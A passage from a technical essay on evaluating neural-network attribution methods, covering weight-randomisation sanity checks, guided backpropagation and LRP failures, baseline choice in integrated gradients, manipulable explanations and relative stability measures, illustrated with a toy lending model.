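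The plain gradient passed, and so did Grad-CAM, which scores regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that gives much cleaner pictures, failed. Its maps barely changed when the upper layers were randomised, and neither did the maps from guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that part of this result came from a bug in the original code, which had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. Their own version still failed, because randomising the final layer left the guided backpropagation map unchanged. The final layer produces the scores for the different classes, so a method that ignores it can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

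Two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, gave mixed results. When the network had learned shuffled labels, the signs of their scores changed, but the outline of the input was still clearly visible. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake such a map for a legitimate one.

The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit the background pixels are zero, so their scores are zero whatever the gradient is. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the pixels are 1 and the rest are 0, and multiply this image by two unrelated gradients made of Gaussian noise. If one ignores the signs of the scores, the correlation between the two maps is

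$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\frac{2}{\pi}}{p - p^2\,\frac{2}{\pi}}$$

which is about 0.58 when a fifth of the pixels are lit. If one keeps the signs, the correlation is zero. So the treatment of signs can decide whether a method passes. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite earlier work in which integrated gradients failed the weight test without signs and passed it with them.

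Even the plain gradient can trace edges. Adebayo and colleagues analyzed a convolutional network that slides a single small filter across the image. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which positions around the pixel activate the filter. The pattern of activation is the same throughout a flat region but changes at an edge, so edges show up in the gradient even when the filter is random.

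### Methods that redraw the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains mathematically why guided backpropagation fails. Most image classifiers set negative values to zero at each layer. Computing the ordinary gradient involves sending a signal backwards from the output and blocking it at every unit whose value was zero. Guided backpropagation also blocks the signal wherever the signal itself is negative.

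Take a network with one layer of random filters $w_i$, and let $y$ be a small patch of the image. The part of the map that comes from this patch is proportional to

$$\sum_i h(v_i)\, w_i\, \mathbb{1}[w_i^{T} y > 0]$$

where $v_i$ is the backward signal reaching filter $i$, and the last factor keeps only the filters that the patch switches on. For the ordinary gradient, $h(v) = v$. The signals are positive as often as negative, so the terms tend to cancel and leave noise, which is an accurate picture of a network that has learned nothing.

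For guided backpropagation, $h(v) = \max(v, 0)$, which is never negative. The filters that survive all point partly in the direction of $y$, since otherwise the patch would not have switched them on. Their components in other directions cancel, but their components along $y$ add up. If the weights and the signals have variance $c^2$, the average term is

$$\frac{c^2}{2\pi} \cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

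which is a copy of the patch. Put the patches together and the map is roughly the original image, whichever class one asks about. Nie and colleagues tried this with 256 random filters and a photograph of a tabby cat. The guided map was a recognisable picture of the cat, and the gradient map was noise.

This is a much more serious problem for premise 4 than the fixed answer was. A method that returns the image itself has a max-sensitivity of exactly $r$. People actually used guided backpropagation because its maps looked good.

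In a trained network the copy is only partial. The first filters respond mainly to edges, so flat patches drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps from a trained network still hardly depended on the class. They compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes across 10,000 photographs, and the average difference was far smaller for guided backpropagation than for the plain gradient.

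They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network took it for a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map stayed almost the same. A stability test would favour the guided map here, even though that map gave nearly the same explanation for "panda" and "busby". In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) call insensitivity to small changes a crucial property of explanations, but only when the changes leave the decision the same. When an attack flips the decision, they want the explanation to change significantly. Max-sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these cases, because it accounts only for how far the input has moved.

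Sixt and colleagues found a different cause that affects a wider group of methods, including common forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score of one class back through the network as "relevance", layer by layer, to the pixels. Some versions count only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector.

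A two-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. Let $(1, 0)$ stand for "explain the cat" and $(0, 1)$ for "explain the dog". The table gives the cosine similarity between the two vectors after both are repeatedly multiplied by one of two matrices.

| Layers passed | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
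| 1 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.976 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0 |

After three layers without negative entries, the explanations of the cat and the dog are practically the same, but with one negative entry they stay perpendicular.

Sixt and colleagues saw the same thing in VGG-16, a standard image classifier. One version of LRP gave nearly identical maps of the same image for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". The SSIM between the map for the right class and the map for a random class was very close to 1 for the affected methods, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, did not have the problem.

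Many methods with this flaw became popular. Sixt and colleagues suggest that people blamed the network when a map looked odd, because they had no correct map to compare it with. The standard datasets also have only one kind of object in each image, so a map that ignores the class will usually outline the right object anyway.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) gives a more charitable account. It argues that these maps represent the input information used in the decision and are not scores for the inputs. If so, some of them may correctly show which parts of an image a network uses, but that doesn't explain why it answered "cat" when a dog was there too.

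### Objections to the randomisation test

An unchanged map proves an error only if the true explanation changed. In the bound $(D - m)/2$, a small $m$ does not prove an error when $D$ is also small, but nobody can measure $D$ directly. Two of the main objections to the randomisation test are reasons to think $D$ is smaller than it looks.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of these checks can depend on the choice of images. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network might also respond mostly to the digit, in which case the two maps would be similar through no fault of the method.

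They then designed tasks in which the correct maps had to differ. In one, they pasted together two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group of classes determined the label. A network trained on these pairs reached about 77 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. In another task, they added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to recognise the shape and another to recognise the digit. Guided backpropagation again highlighted the right object for each network.

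Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model. But they argue that both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass a carefully designed test, so the test gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Yona and Greenfeld's results are compatible with those of Nie and colleagues, though they appear to conflict. Yona and Greenfeld compared trained networks with networks whose layers were all random, including the early ones. Nie and colleagues had found that the early layers determine which patches of the image survive in a guided map. A guided map can therefore depend on what the early layers have learned and still ignore the final layer. In the espresso task, the more telling check would be to generate a map for a different class from the same network.

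Binder and colleagues object that the test randomises the network from the output down, which leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. A faithful explanation must therefore give that pixel a score near zero both before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, the surface of a lake and areas of grass and skin stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps.

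Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. In one such network, ResNet-34, Binder and colleagues randomised single layers and found that the scores for the 1,000 classes remained significantly correlated with the originals. Since the model had changed so little, a faithful map should not have changed much.

They also found that noise does extremely well on the test. The formula for SSIM includes the factor

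$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C_2$ is a small constant. A method that returns fresh random numbers every time has a covariance of about zero, so its SSIM is close to zero, which counts as an excellent result. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, and this may be part of the reason they pass. A large $m$ is no proof of truth, just as a small one was no proof when only the input changed.

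Binder and colleagues blurred patches of each photograph and checked whether the patches each method scored highest had the largest effect on the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input and integrated gradients. This reverses the ranking from the randomisation test and is good evidence that a map can fail that test and still locate important regions. But the photographs came from ImageNet and usually show one main object, so a method could do well by outlining the object without showing why the network gave it that label.

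Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should not be used to rank methods, and they are surely right. The test is best at catching a method whose explanation stays the same when the true explanation must have changed. The identical maps for the cat and the spaniel are a failure of this kind, even if these objections are correct.

Recent papers differ in how much they conclude from the test. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) makes modest use of it. Its maps can look like the output of an edge detector, so the paper checks whether they are by randomising all of a network's weights and recomputing the maps for 100 photographs. The new maps had a correlation of only 0.278 with the originals, and the selected regions overlapped by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results are enough to reject the idea that the maps depend only on the photographs, but not to show that the maps are right.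 *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) also treats the test as a complementary diagnostic and acknowledges its shortcomings.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) lists randomisation as a test of fidelity. It randomises ten layers and scores each method by one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps. Maps of pure noise would score close to the maximum. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a 2024 version of the test that first averages the maps over noisy copies of the input. This should reduce the advantage of noisy methods, but the test would still check whether an explanation depends on the model, not whether it describes the model correctly.

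### Errors that survive both tests

An explanation can be stable, depend on the model's weights and still mislead. Shah and colleagues built a dataset of images, each made of two blocks stacked vertically in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label, and the other contains a meaningless pattern. Networks trained on these images were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed their answers, so the networks were evidently relying on the digit.

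The gradient nevertheless highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights the pattern because the digit occupies that position in other images. When they always put the digit on top, the gradient highlighted only the top block.

They proved a similar result for a simpler dataset. In one version, each input has ten numbers, and one of the first five carries the signal. An infinitely wide network can classify every example correctly even though, for every input, its gradient has exactly the same size on all five numbers. A map of those sizes would be perfectly stable across the data but would never identify the number that carried the signal.

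In these cases, the gradient correctly measures how the network would respond to a small change. The error is to conclude, as people usually do, that the network relied on the features with the largest gradients for this input. The gradient passes both the stability and weight randomisation tests, so neither test reveals this error.

People can also deliberately build models whose explanations look stable and harmless but hide what the model relies on. But a user can easily produce a stable but wrong explanation accidentally by choosing a poor baseline.

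Some explanation methods compare the input with a reference input called a baseline. Integrated gradients, for example, multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference $x_i - \bar{x}_i$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the baseline value of feature $i$. A feature that equals its baseline value therefore scores zero, however the model uses it. The usual baseline for images is all black, so black pixels score zero even when a classifier recognises black cats by their colour.

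Suppose a lender's risk score is

$$f(x) = 10 - 2x_1 + 3x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the applicant's years of credit history and $x_2$ is the number of missed payments. An applicant with no credit history and one missed payment gets a score of 13. The table shows how integrated gradients would explain this with two different baselines.

| Baseline | Score for credit history | Score for missed payment |
|---|---|---|
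| No credit history, no missed payments | 0 | 3 |
| Five years of credit history, no missed payments | 10 | 3 |

If a five-year credit history is typical, having none is the main reason this applicant looks riskier than most people. With the first baseline, the explanation omits that reason for this applicant and for every other applicant without a credit history.

Stability doesn't distinguish the two explanations. For this model, a small change to the application changes both by the same amount, because the baseline cancels when we subtract the explanation before the change from the one after, so both have a max-sensitivity of $3r$. Randomising the weights doesn't help either, because the score for the missed payment would change and the method would seem to depend on the model, but the score for credit history would stay at zero.

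Even removing features can fail to reveal the problem, because some evaluations of explanations also need a reference value, as Subhash and colleagues note. If the evaluator "removes" credit history by setting it to zero, nothing changes for this applicant, so credit history seems not to have mattered.

A score of zero is technically correct if the question is how this applicant compares with someone who also has no credit history. Sarpong and Commey attribute most failures of attribution to using a method to answer a question it was not designed for. That is a fair defense of the method, but the applicant sees only the score, without the question it answers.

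Kindermans and colleagues devised a test that can expose some bad baselines. It adds a constant to the input and adjusts the model so that every output stays the same. Since the model's behaviour has not changed, the explanation should not change either. Nielsen and colleagues call this requirement input invariance.

Suppose the lender moves to new software that adds 5 to everyone's years of credit history, and the constant in the model rises from 10 to 20 to compensate. Every applicant gets the same risk score as before. But if the lender keeps zero as the baseline, it now represents someone with minus five years of credit history. The explanation used to give the applicant's lack of credit history a score of 0. It now gives it −10, which wrongly makes it look like the strongest point in the applicant's favor. The max-sensitivity is still $3r$.

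## Unstable explanations that are right

Premise 1 of the argument from stability to truth is that the model treats nearby inputs alike. This can be false even for a very simple model. Suppose a lender calculates two warning scores for every applicant, $x_1$ for debts and $x_2$ for missed payments, and uses the larger one as the risk score:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

One applicant has warning scores of $(1.01, 1.00)$ and another has $(1.00, 1.01)$. Both get a risk score of 1.01, and the two inputs are only about 0.014 apart. For the first applicant, slightly lowering the debt score lowers the risk score by the same amount, while slightly lowering the missed-payment score has no effect, so the gradient is $(1, 0)$. For the second applicant, the effects are reversed and the gradient is $(0, 1)$. The attribution is correct for both applicants, even though it reverses between two almost identical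 inputs.

The gradient scores very badly on measures of stability. The two gradients are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, apart, so the local Lipschitz ratio is at least 100. If the warning scores differ by $t$ instead of 0.01, the ratio between the two points is $1/t$, which grows without limit as $t$ shrinks. An evaluator who assumed that the true explanation was the same for both applicants would set $\delta = 0$ in the earlier formula $(m - \delta)/2$ and conclude that the gradient is wrong by at least 0.7 for one of them. In fact its error is zero, because the true explanation changes just as much as the gradient does.

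A steadier explanation, such as $(0.5, 0.5)$ for everyone, would be worse. For the first applicant, it would imply that lowering the missed-payment score by 0.004 would lower the risk by 0.002, when it would not lower the risk. For independent random changes of variance $\sigma^2$ that are too small to alter which score is larger, the gradient has an infidelity of 0 and the steady explanation has an infidelity of $\sigma^2/2$.

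However, how much a correct explanation changes under perturbation depends on the question it answers. The table compares the gradient with two methods that use an applicant with warning scores of zero as the reference.

| Method | First applicant | Second applicant | Distance between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 1.43 |
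| Shapley values | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 0.01 |

Integrated gradients reverse too, because whichever score is larger at the end of the path from zero is larger all the way along it. Shapley values barely change, and they split the credit almost equally because either warning score alone would have produced a risk of about 1. That suits someone who wants to divide the credit between the two scores, but an applicant who wants to know which score to lower first needs an explanation that reverses.

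Real neural networks contain many switches like this one. The most common unit in them, the ReLU, passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. A network can compute the lender's model with one such switch:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

The unit is on for the first applicant and off for the second.

### Photographs that look the same

Researchers first encountered the problem with image classifiers. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) found that imperceptible changes to a photograph could dramatically change the attributions without changing the predicted label. Explanations based on influential training examples were similarly vulnerable.

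In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) went further and chose the new explanation in advance. For example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its attribution map matched the map for a photograph of a cat, without visibly changing the dog. They did this for 100 randomly selected images with each of six attribution methods, using the classifier VGG-16. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001.

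Their explanation of how this is possible starts with all the inputs that give the same output $c$:

$$S = \{p : g(p) = c\}$$

where $g$ is the network's score for the winning class. With two features, $S$ is like a contour line on a map. The gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to the contour. Where the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it can turn the uphill direction a long way without any change in height.

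The lender's contour for a risk of 1.01 has a right-angled corner at $(1.01, 1.01)$. The two applicants are on opposite sides of the corner, each 0.01 from it, so the gradient turns by 90 degrees between them.

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on how far the gradient can turn. They scale it to length 1, which gives a direction $n$, and replace each ReLU with a rounded version called softplus:

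$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta z})$$

A larger $\beta$ makes the bend sharper and closer to a ReLU's. For two points $p$ and $q$ on the same surface of constant output, and as long as the gradient stays clear of zero nearby,

$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d_S(p, q) \le \beta C\, d_S(p, q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature of the surface in that region, $d_S$ is the distance from $p$ to $q$ along the surface, and $C$ depends on the network's weights.

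The limit can be loose for two reasons. First, the distance along a curved surface can be much greater than the straight-line distance, so two photographs that look identical may be far apart along the surface. Second, the limit grows with curvature. Rounding off the lender's model in this way gives the contour a maximum curvature of $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 1$, the directions for the two applicants can differ by at most about 0.01. With $\beta = 1000$, the limit is about 13, which rules out nothing, because two directions of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart. A true ReLU has a kink where the curvature is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit.

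### The method, the model or the expectation

These experiments might reveal a fault in the attribution method, in the network, or in the expectation that attributions should be stable. The gradient method, at least, does not seem to be at fault, because it gave the network's correct gradient at both the original photograph and the altered one. Dombrowski and colleagues name the large curvature of the network's decision function as an important cause of the instability, although they also propose smoothing the explanations as a remedy.

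That defence doesn't apply to every method they tested. Their theorem covers only the gradient, but they also made guided backpropagation and a form of LRP produce maps chosen in advance. Those methods compute something other than the gradient, so the theorem gives no reason to think that their altered maps were right.

Whether the network is at fault depends on what people want from it. A doctor might reasonably refuse to use a classifier whose sensitivity to each part of a scan shifts completely when the scan changes imperceptibly. But the doctor can only discover this from an explanation that shifts too, because one that stayed the same would hide the defect.

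I think much of the problem lies in expecting stability. A gradient describes the effect of slight changes to one input, and that description can stop being true at the next kink. For either of the lender's applicants, the nearest kink is about 0.007 away. Anyone who reads the gradient as a general account of applicants with similar scores is assuming more than the method provides. It would help to report each explanation with the distance over which it holds.

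*Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) argues that a faithful method should reflect a model's discontinuities, and that we should demand robust scores only when the model itself is robust. It suggests that the problem arises mainly with discrete data, where evaluators create neighbouring inputs by masking whole words or pixels. That can't be the whole explanation, since Dombrowski and colleagues got their results with very slight changes to pixel values. A robust model also isn't enough to justify demanding robust scores. The lender's model is robust by any ordinary standard, because its output never changes by more than the larger of the changes to its two inputs, yet its gradient still reverses.

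Some of the measured instability also comes from the way researchers compare maps. A common measure is overlap, the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that remain in the top $k$ after the change. Overlap can collapse if the whole map shifts by one pixel, even though the map still highlights the same part of the object. *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, 2023) therefore counted a pixel as matched if it was within one pixel of a top-scoring pixel in the other map. This raised the overlap for integrated gradients from near 40 per cent to above 90 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), using images altered with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues.

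That is a large correction, but part of it comes from the looser match, which would raise the overlap even between unrelated maps. Kamath and colleagues used the top 100 pixels, and each one now has a three-by-three window around it. A hundred such windows can contain up to 900 pixels, more than the 784 in the whole image. Top-scoring pixels tend to cluster, so the real coverage must be smaller.

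### When the reasoning really changes

The gradient is a narrow kind of explanation, so the discussion so far leaves open whether a model generally reasons in the same way about similar inputs. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested this for language models in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. They object to the common argument that an attribution method is unreliable if it gives different attributions for two similar texts with the same predicted label. The model may have reasoned differently about the two texts. As they point out, the same label is very weak evidence of the same reasoning, since a two-label classifier that reasoned at random would still give both texts the same label half the time.

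To find out whether the reasoning changed, Ju and colleagues built a two-stage model that let them see, without an attribution method, which words it used. The first stage selects some of the words in a text, and the second predicts the label from only those words. If the selected words change, the information behind the prediction has changed too.

They trained this model on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and had it select about 20 per cent of the words. It was 85.6 per cent accurate. They then replaced words in each sentence with synonyms, keeping the meaning and the predicted label the same, and searched for the version whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. They counted a synonym as a match for the word it replaced.

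After changes to 10 per cent of the words, 31.8 per cent of the sentences had a version for which a faithful list of the words behind the prediction had to change completely. After changes to 20 per cent, the figure was 50.5 per cent.

The results were less extreme on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Ju and colleagues measured overlap with an F1 score, which is 1 for identical selections and 0 for selections with no shared words. With 10 per cent of the words changed, the average score was 0.32 on SST-2 and between 0.43 and 0.52 on the two parts of MNLI. But the model selected 40 per cent of the words on MNLI, and larger selections overlap more easily.

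This is good evidence that premise 1 can fail in a trained language model, but not that it usually does. Ju and colleagues searched for the worst case, and a random synonym would presumably do less damage. They also used an unusual model, in which each word is either selected or left out. An ordinary network uses every word, so its reliance on particular words may shift more gradually.

The result also bears on Yin and colleagues' test with Yelp reviews, in which LIME had the best comprehensiveness but almost no stability. If swapping in synonyms changed how the network used words, LIME's explanations may have changed because they correctly reflected that. Yin and colleagues held the network's score almost constant, which is a stricter condition than keeping the label, but nobody has shown that it is strict enough to keep the network's use of words the same.

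To make the comparison fairer, Ju and colleagues suggest testing attribution methods on models trained to resist small changes, or leaving out low-confidence predictions. Either should make premise 1 closer to true, but the results would then apply only to resistant models or confident predictions, and users need explanations for other models and predictions too. Training for resistance may also help little on harder problems. Kamath and colleagues found that it made attributions more robust on smaller datasets but not on larger ones.

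### Models whose outputs jump

If a model's output jumps, there is a mathematical argument that a faithful explanation must jump with it. Sengupta and colleagues state the argument as a theorem in the appendix to their paper on the Explanation Reliability Index. They call an explanation $E$ "locally faithful" at an input $x$ if there is some constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $x'$ close to $x$,

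$$d(E(x), E(x')) \ge c\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|$$

where $d$ is the distance between two explanations. In words, the explanation has to change by at least a fixed fraction of the change in the output. They introduced this condition to exclude explanations that never change.

Suppose that, for some inputs arbitrarily close to $x$, the model's output differs from its output at $x$ by at least $\eta$. The condition then forces the explanation to change by at least $c\eta$ for those inputs. Stability requires that change to shrink to zero as the inputs approach $x$, so no locally faithful explanation is stable at $x$.

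For example, a lender might add 2 to the risk score of anyone who earns less than 30,000 a year. If $c$ is one half, the explanations for an applicant who earns 30,000 and another who earns one cent less must differ by at least 1. Identical explanations would not account for the gap of 2 in their scores.

The proof is sound, but "locally faithful" isn't a good definition of faithfulness. The linear model $3x_1 - 2x_2$ has the gradient $(3, -2)$ everywhere. This gradient describes the model exactly, but it fails the condition for any value of $c$ because the output changes between inputs and the gradient doesn't. Sengupta and colleagues use the constant gradient of a linear model as an example of perfect stability, so their example isn't locally faithful by their own definition. They say the condition is only meant to stop large changes in output from going unexplained, but the inequality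 as written also covers small changes.

Nor does meeting the condition make an explanation true. Suppose the $d$ feature scores always add up to the model's output minus a constant, as Shapley values do if the reference stays fixed. Then the scores can't all stay the same when the output changes, and a standard inequality gives

$$\|E(x) - E(x')\| \ge \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,|f(x) - f(x')|$$

where $d$ now stands for the number of features. So Shapley values are locally faithful with $c = 1/\sqrt{d}$. But swapping two features' scores leaves the total unchanged, so the swapped Shapley values of the linear model are locally faithful too, though nearly always wrong.

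The theorem is best read as a result about explanations whose scores add up to the output. These explanations must jump when the output jumps. That covers decision trees and lenders with cut-offs, whose outputs can change suddenly. It leaves out most neural networks, including those made of ReLUs, and $\max(x_1, x_2)$, because they are continuous. The lender's two applicants have the same risk score, so the inequality doesn't require their explanations to differ. Their gradients reverse because the slope of the model jumps, which can happen without a jump in the output.

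Sengupta and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't make stability impossible in general, and they suggest either smoothing the model or measuring stability away from the places where it jumps. The second suggestion amounts to comparing only inputs that the model treats alike, and several other researchers have tried to build that restriction into the measure itself.

### Comparing only inputs that the model treats alike

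Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that the usual stability measures assume the model behaves the same way on similar inputs. They argue that an explanation should vary where the model's behaviour varies. In their example, a small network puts a point and its slightly altered copies in the same class, but its internal values for some copies are far from those for the original and resemble those for the other class.

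Their solution is to divide the change in the explanation by the change in something else. Relative input stability uses the change in the input, relative representation stability uses the change in the network's internal values, and relative output stability uses the change in its raw output scores, called logits. The last of these is

$$\text{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{E(x) - E(x')}{E(x)} \right\|}{\max\left(\|h(x) - h(x')\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

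where $h$ is the logit and $\epsilon_{\min}$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The top line is the proportional change in each feature's score. The maximum covers nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class, and a high value means low stability.

Agarwal and colleagues tested all three measures on records of bank clients, criminal defendants and people's incomes. They took 100 test cases from each dataset, made 50 slightly altered copies of each, and compared seven ways of assigning scores, including random numbers as a control. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable on the measures that use internal values and logits, by an average of 12.7 per cent.

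Dividing the change in an explanation by the change in the model makes sense if the two should be proportional. Relative input instability provably can't exceed relative representation instability multiplied by a constant and by the largest factor by which the network's first layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. An explanation can therefore look unstable relative to the input partly because the network magnifies small differences.

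But relative output stability gives the worst possible result for the lender's two applicants, even though the explanation follows the model and the measure was designed not to penalize that. The two outputs are the same, so the denominator falls to $\epsilon_{\min}$, and dividing a large change in the explanation by such a tiny number gives an enormous result. (Strictly, the formula breaks down here, since one of the gradient's two scores is zero and has no proportional change.)

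Internal values are more promising. The ReLU in the lender's network has a value of 0.01 for the first applicant and 0 for the second. The absolute difference is tiny, but it is a fall of 100 per cent, which fairly describes the unit turning off. The proportional change from the second applicant to the first is undefined, because the starting value is zero. A general measure would need to account for the fact that a small change in a unit's value can completely change its role.

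Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, use a simpler filter. They discard an image and its altered copy if the network's top class differs between the two, since an explanation of "cat" should differ from an explanation of "dog". They compare four attribution methods on four networks, using about 70,000 images and five alterations: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression.

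The filter kept roughly 1 per cent or fewer of the pairs from CIFAR-10 and the everyday scenes in MS-COCO after the shift, the brightness change and the compression. On ImageNet, the third dataset, it kept 63.3 per cent of all pairs. The exact rates are uncertain because the published averages for the five changes don't match those for the three datasets. The networks had no extra training on CIFAR-10 or MS-COCO, which probably made their predictions easier to change. A researcher who skipped the filter in such conditions would mostly be comparing explanations of different predictions.

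Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar scored the surviving pairs from 0 to 1 by averaging SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest scores in each map. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM scored 0.722, integrated gradients 0.457 and LIME 0.332. They suggest that Grad-CAM scores highest because its maps start as only seven by seven cells, which absorbs small changes.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar's test on rotated images can give a correct explanation a lower stability score. They compare the attribution maps for the original and rotated images pixel by pixel, without rotating the second map back. If a network recognises a dog by its ears and the photograph rotates by 15 degrees, the highlighted region should move with the ears, but the comparison counts that movement as instability. Rotation and shifting together gave an average score of 0.497, against 0.557 for brightness and noise. They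 take this to mean that tests using only noise overestimate the robustness of attributions, but some of the gap may come from maps that followed the object.

The filter also allows large changes in the network's output as long as the top class stays the same. As Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge, a pair would still count if the network's confidence fell from 99 per cent to 40 per cent.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, set a stricter condition. They define two inputs as similar if they are close together, have the same predicted class and have logits for that class within $\delta$ of each other. Output similarity-based robustness is the average distance between an input's attributions and those of its similar inputs, so a lower value means greater robustness. To find similar inputs, they trained a separate image generator for each original image,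 using about 1,500 copies of that image.

The new measure was meant to reflect the attribution method, not the quality of the network. It was tested on a good and a bad network trained on each of three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays. The good CIFAR-10 network was 83.9 per cent accurate and the bad one 56.9 per cent. An older measure of sensitivity ranked the methods differently for these two networks, placing integrated gradients last on the good one and fourth on the bad one. On every dataset, the new measure ranked the methods in the same order for the good network as for the bad one.

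As defined, Kiourti and colleagues' measure uses the raw distance between attributions, so a method that divided all its scores by ten would look ten times as robust. The constant order of the methods, which they take as a sign that they have separated the method from the model, could therefore arise simply because some methods always produce smaller scores than others.

Their condition is also looser than it seems. Their examples use $\delta = 5$. If the logits for the other classes stay fixed, a change of 5 in the predicted class's logit multiplies or divides its odds by about 148. They chose a large $\delta$ to capture a wide range of similar images, but it is hard to say that a network treats two images alike when its odds differ that much.

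Kiourti and colleagues measured faithfulness by replacing random sets of pixels with a baseline and checking whether each set's total attribution correlated with the fall in the logit. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but the least faithful. Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input were among the less robust methods and scored higher on faithfulness. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a trade-off between robustness and faithfulness.

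Anyone who chose between these methods by stability would have chosen badly by this test. But the test isn't quite fair to SmoothGrad. For MNIST the baseline is a black image, so replacing a black pixel changes nothing, as integrated gradients with the same baseline correctly predict. SmoothGrad reports an average gradient, which can be large for a black pixel because brightening it would change the model's output. Its last place reflects this difference in what is measured as well as any error.

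### Why equal outputs are not enough

The lender's two applicants pass all these filters. They are close together and have the same risk score, so they would get the same decision. Tightening $\delta$ doesn't exclude them, since the gap between their outputs is already zero. By each of these standards, the model treats them alike and the reversal of the gradient counts as instability. Yet the model's output depended on the debt score in one case and on the missed payments in the other.

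A stricter condition does separate them. If two inputs switch on exactly the same ReLUs in a network, the network computes the same linear function $w^{T}x + b$ for both, so its gradient is also the same. A method that is meant to report the gradient but gives two different answers must be wrong at least once. The applicants don't meet this condition because the single ReLU is on for one and off for the other, so their gradients can differ without either being wrong.

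When the switches match, the gradient passes the test automatically, so the test can reveal errors only in other methods' attempts to report the gradient. For LIME or Shapley values, matching switches are less conclusive, because those methods also depend on how the network responds to altered copies of the input, and the copies may flip other switches. In a large network, even a tiny change to a photograph will probably flip a few of the many thousands of units. Deciding whether those few matter to the prediction takes the kind of knowledge about the network's reasoning that people wanted from the explanation.

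## Whether smoothing makes an explanation more or less faithful

If an attribution keeps flipping between neighbouring inputs, one remedy is to average it over many of them. SmoothGrad does this to the gradient. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives three steps: add Gaussian noise to copies of the input, compute the gradient for each copy, and average the gradients. With $n$ copies, the attribution is

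$$\hat{g}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

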